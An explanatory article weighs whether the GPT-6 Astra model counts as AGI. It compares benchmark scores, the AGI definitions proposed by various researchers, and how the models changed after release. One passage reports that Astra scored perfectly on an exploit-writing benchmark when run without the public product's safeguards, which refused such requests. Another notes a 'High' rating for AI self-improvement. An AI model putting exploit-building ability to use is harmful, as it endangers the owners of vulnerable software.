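Astra's standing among its rivals also depended on who evaluated it. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, called the release the "end of one era, start of another". On Epoch's FrontierMath, Astra scored well above every rival in OpenAI's table. But Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, found almost no overall improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

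| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% | 63.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 63.1 |

The two organisations measured different things. FrontierMath covers one subject, in which Astra had improved a great deal. The Intelligence Index combines many kinds of test, so losses on some can cancel gains on others. According to Live Science, Artificial Analysis found that Astra had got worse at customer service, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents, and had dropped in the rankings for workplace tasks. Astra also cost about 75% more per task than Sol on general intelligence tests.

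Artificial Analysis then revised its index. Opus 5 had led by about two points in version 4.1.1. In version 4.3, which combines ten tests, Astra leads by 53 to 51, according to its comparison *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*. The new version includes AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and OpenAI's figures put Astra ahead of Opus 5 on both. Changing the tests was apparently enough to reverse the order. Artificial Analysis has since added a separate Progress Index, which uses the same statistical approach as Epoch's Capabilities Index.

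### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. It wrote that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, so passing or failing any one test would not settle whether Astra is AGI. The evidence is of three kinds.

The strongest independent test result for Astra itself is from ARC-AGI-3. The Society also cites OpenAI's figures for mathematics, computer use and professional work. These are scores on a scale, with no pass mark for AGI.

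The Society relies on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. A new model can probably do what an older one did, but Astra did worse than Sol on some tasks, and a model's success at passing for human depends heavily on its instructions. The Lovelace Test may also be too easy for neural networks, since their designers can't fully explain even ordinary outputs.

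The Society notes that Astra has not been directly tested on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The proposals it lists include the coffee test and the robot student test, which both need a machine that can act in the physical world. OpenAI's launch results contain no robotics scores, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* later gave Astra's score as 29.8% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot.

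The Society also included the ten tasks from the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. In a post quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Astra may have made progress on one, turning mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the mathematics of fluids, and said it had used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. But the bet requires far more than one proof, and other mathematicians still had to examine this one.

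A more capable internal model had produced the proof. The Society warned against crediting Astra with it, because when abilities are spread across several systems, no single system necessarily has them all.

### The judgements and their reasons

François Chollet was among those who reviewed ARC Prize's post on Astra before publication. The foundation called the model a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It declined to call Astra AGI, mainly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The foundation is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.

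Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He thinks that no single test will ever cover all of general intelligence, and that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of it, the ability to adapt efficiently.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra has reached AGI, because the term has no definition stable enough to judge Astra against. If OpenAI means "generally smarter than humans", she wants to know which humans, at what tasks, and with which tools. Her argument is a good reply to Brockman and Huang, who answered none of these questions, but it would also prevent anyone from showing that Astra is not AGI. An assessor can avoid this problem by choosing one definition and judging Astra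 only against it.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also noted that enthusiasts had received early access to Astra and sceptics had not, so the first opinions were likely to be favourable. He had raised his deeper objection before Astra, in an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World (2026), where he argued that language models are flawed imitators that often fail on material unlike their training data. He thinks the mind has parts that work in different ways, and he would combine different methods instead of relying on one large network.

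Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes the opposite view. It accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint about difficulty is fair, but Marcus did not invent a harder standard after seeing Astra. He and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, before the definition appeared.

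Brockman is the clearest example of someone whose estimate changed. Earlier in 2026 he described himself as "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, according to R&D World. He said it would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In September he emphasized Astra's skill at filling in forms, using spreadsheets and navigating websites, so he may have been applying the same criterion. The scores don't support him very well on this, because a model that gets 41.4% on business workflows still fails at too many computer tasks to meet that criterion.

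Others put little weight on the label. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Economists quoted by Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, looked at real interest rates instead. If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract their money. Real interest rates are a useful check on forecasts of explosive growth but a weak test of AGI, because investors could be wrong and a system could match human abilities for years before it transformed the economy.

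### What the disagreement is about

Much of this dispute would remain even if everyone accepted every score. It has at least five parts, and testing can help resolve some much more than others.

Tests can show whether Astra meets a particular definition of AGI, but not which definition is correct. There is a strong case that Astra reaches the Emerging level in Morris and colleagues' framework, but its workflow scores are strong evidence that it does not meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Results on games alone cannot establish that it meets ARC Prize's definition, which covers every human skill.

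**The weight of weak areas.** Brockman accepts that AGI will be uneven, while Walsh treats failure at something trivial as strong evidence that a system is not AGI. Walsh's prediction is easy to test by giving the same simple tasks to Astra and to a group of eight-year-olds. He is probably right, since even leading models still make repeated mistakes on some of the elementary questions in Google DeepMind's recent exam. But such failures would persuade only people who think AGI must have no weakness of this kind. Someone who compares Astra with an individual person may reply that every person has weaknesses too.

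**Reliability.** Testers can measure this by repeating tasks. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, the later GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If it were equally likely to get any question right and its errors were independent, its accuracy on a single attempt would be

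$$0.625^{1/5} \approx 0.91, \text{ or } 91\%$$

If it instead always got the same questions right and the same ones wrong, its accuracy would be 62.5%. Publishing both the single-attempt score and the five-attempt score would show how often it repeats the same mistakes. Whether either score is good enough depends on the work, since a researcher who checks every number can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in an unattended payment system.

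**Model or whole system.** ARC-AGI-3 showed how much Astra's score depends on the software that preserves its reasoning. Safety filters raise a similar problem. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran the test without the public product's safeguards. At launch the product refused such requests, so ordinary users did not get this ability. Testers can measure each version, but people must decide whether a claim about "Astra" refers to the bare model, the model with its memory and tools, or the product on sale.

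**Inner mechanism.** Tests can check one prediction of Marcus's objection. If language models mostly imitate, they should do much worse on tasks unlike those in their training. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against a simple version of this view. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for the games' rules and plans, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to keep track of what to do. That looks more like working with rules than copying remembered answers, though the notes don't show how the network produced them. New kinds of task could provide further evidence for or against Marcus's prediction. But no test of behaviour could settle the matter for someone who thinks that a system built the wrong way would lack general intelligence even if it behaved perfectly. The philosophers who debated the *Nature* article on human-level AI disagreed on this point.

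### What has changed since September

Astra lost its lead on AutomationBench within about two months. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times. This is a large gain in one of Astra's weaker areas, although both scores are still only about half the maximum. Fable 5.2 also reached 64.9% on the robot benchmark, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports improvement even on robotic tasks it did not explicitly train the model to do. If the improvement extends to real robots in unfamiliar places, the coffee test may soon be worth running.

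OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2, but the comparison was uneven. According to IBTimes UK, the leaderboard counted all 122 tasks for GPT-6.2 Astra but only 113 for Fable 5.2, excluding nine in which a fallback model had taken over.

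Even the baseline score for such comparisons can be uncertain. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new record on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing, by beating GPT-6 Astra by 9 points. OpenAI originally reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but Hindustan Times reports 68.1%. Adding 9 points to OpenAI's figure gives 73.6%, which is below the 74.6% reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, while adding them to Hindustan Times's figure gives 77.1%, which would be a record.

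According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning that it can speed up the development of new AI. This matters to the AGI debate because self-improvement is one of the abilities that ARC Prize wants to test next. However, the rating is OpenAI's own, and a model can help people do research faster without being able to do the research by itself.

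Users' judgements of the newer models are still mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks it is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most household purposes. Ethan Mollick still judged Fable 5.2 to be only "almost" AGI.
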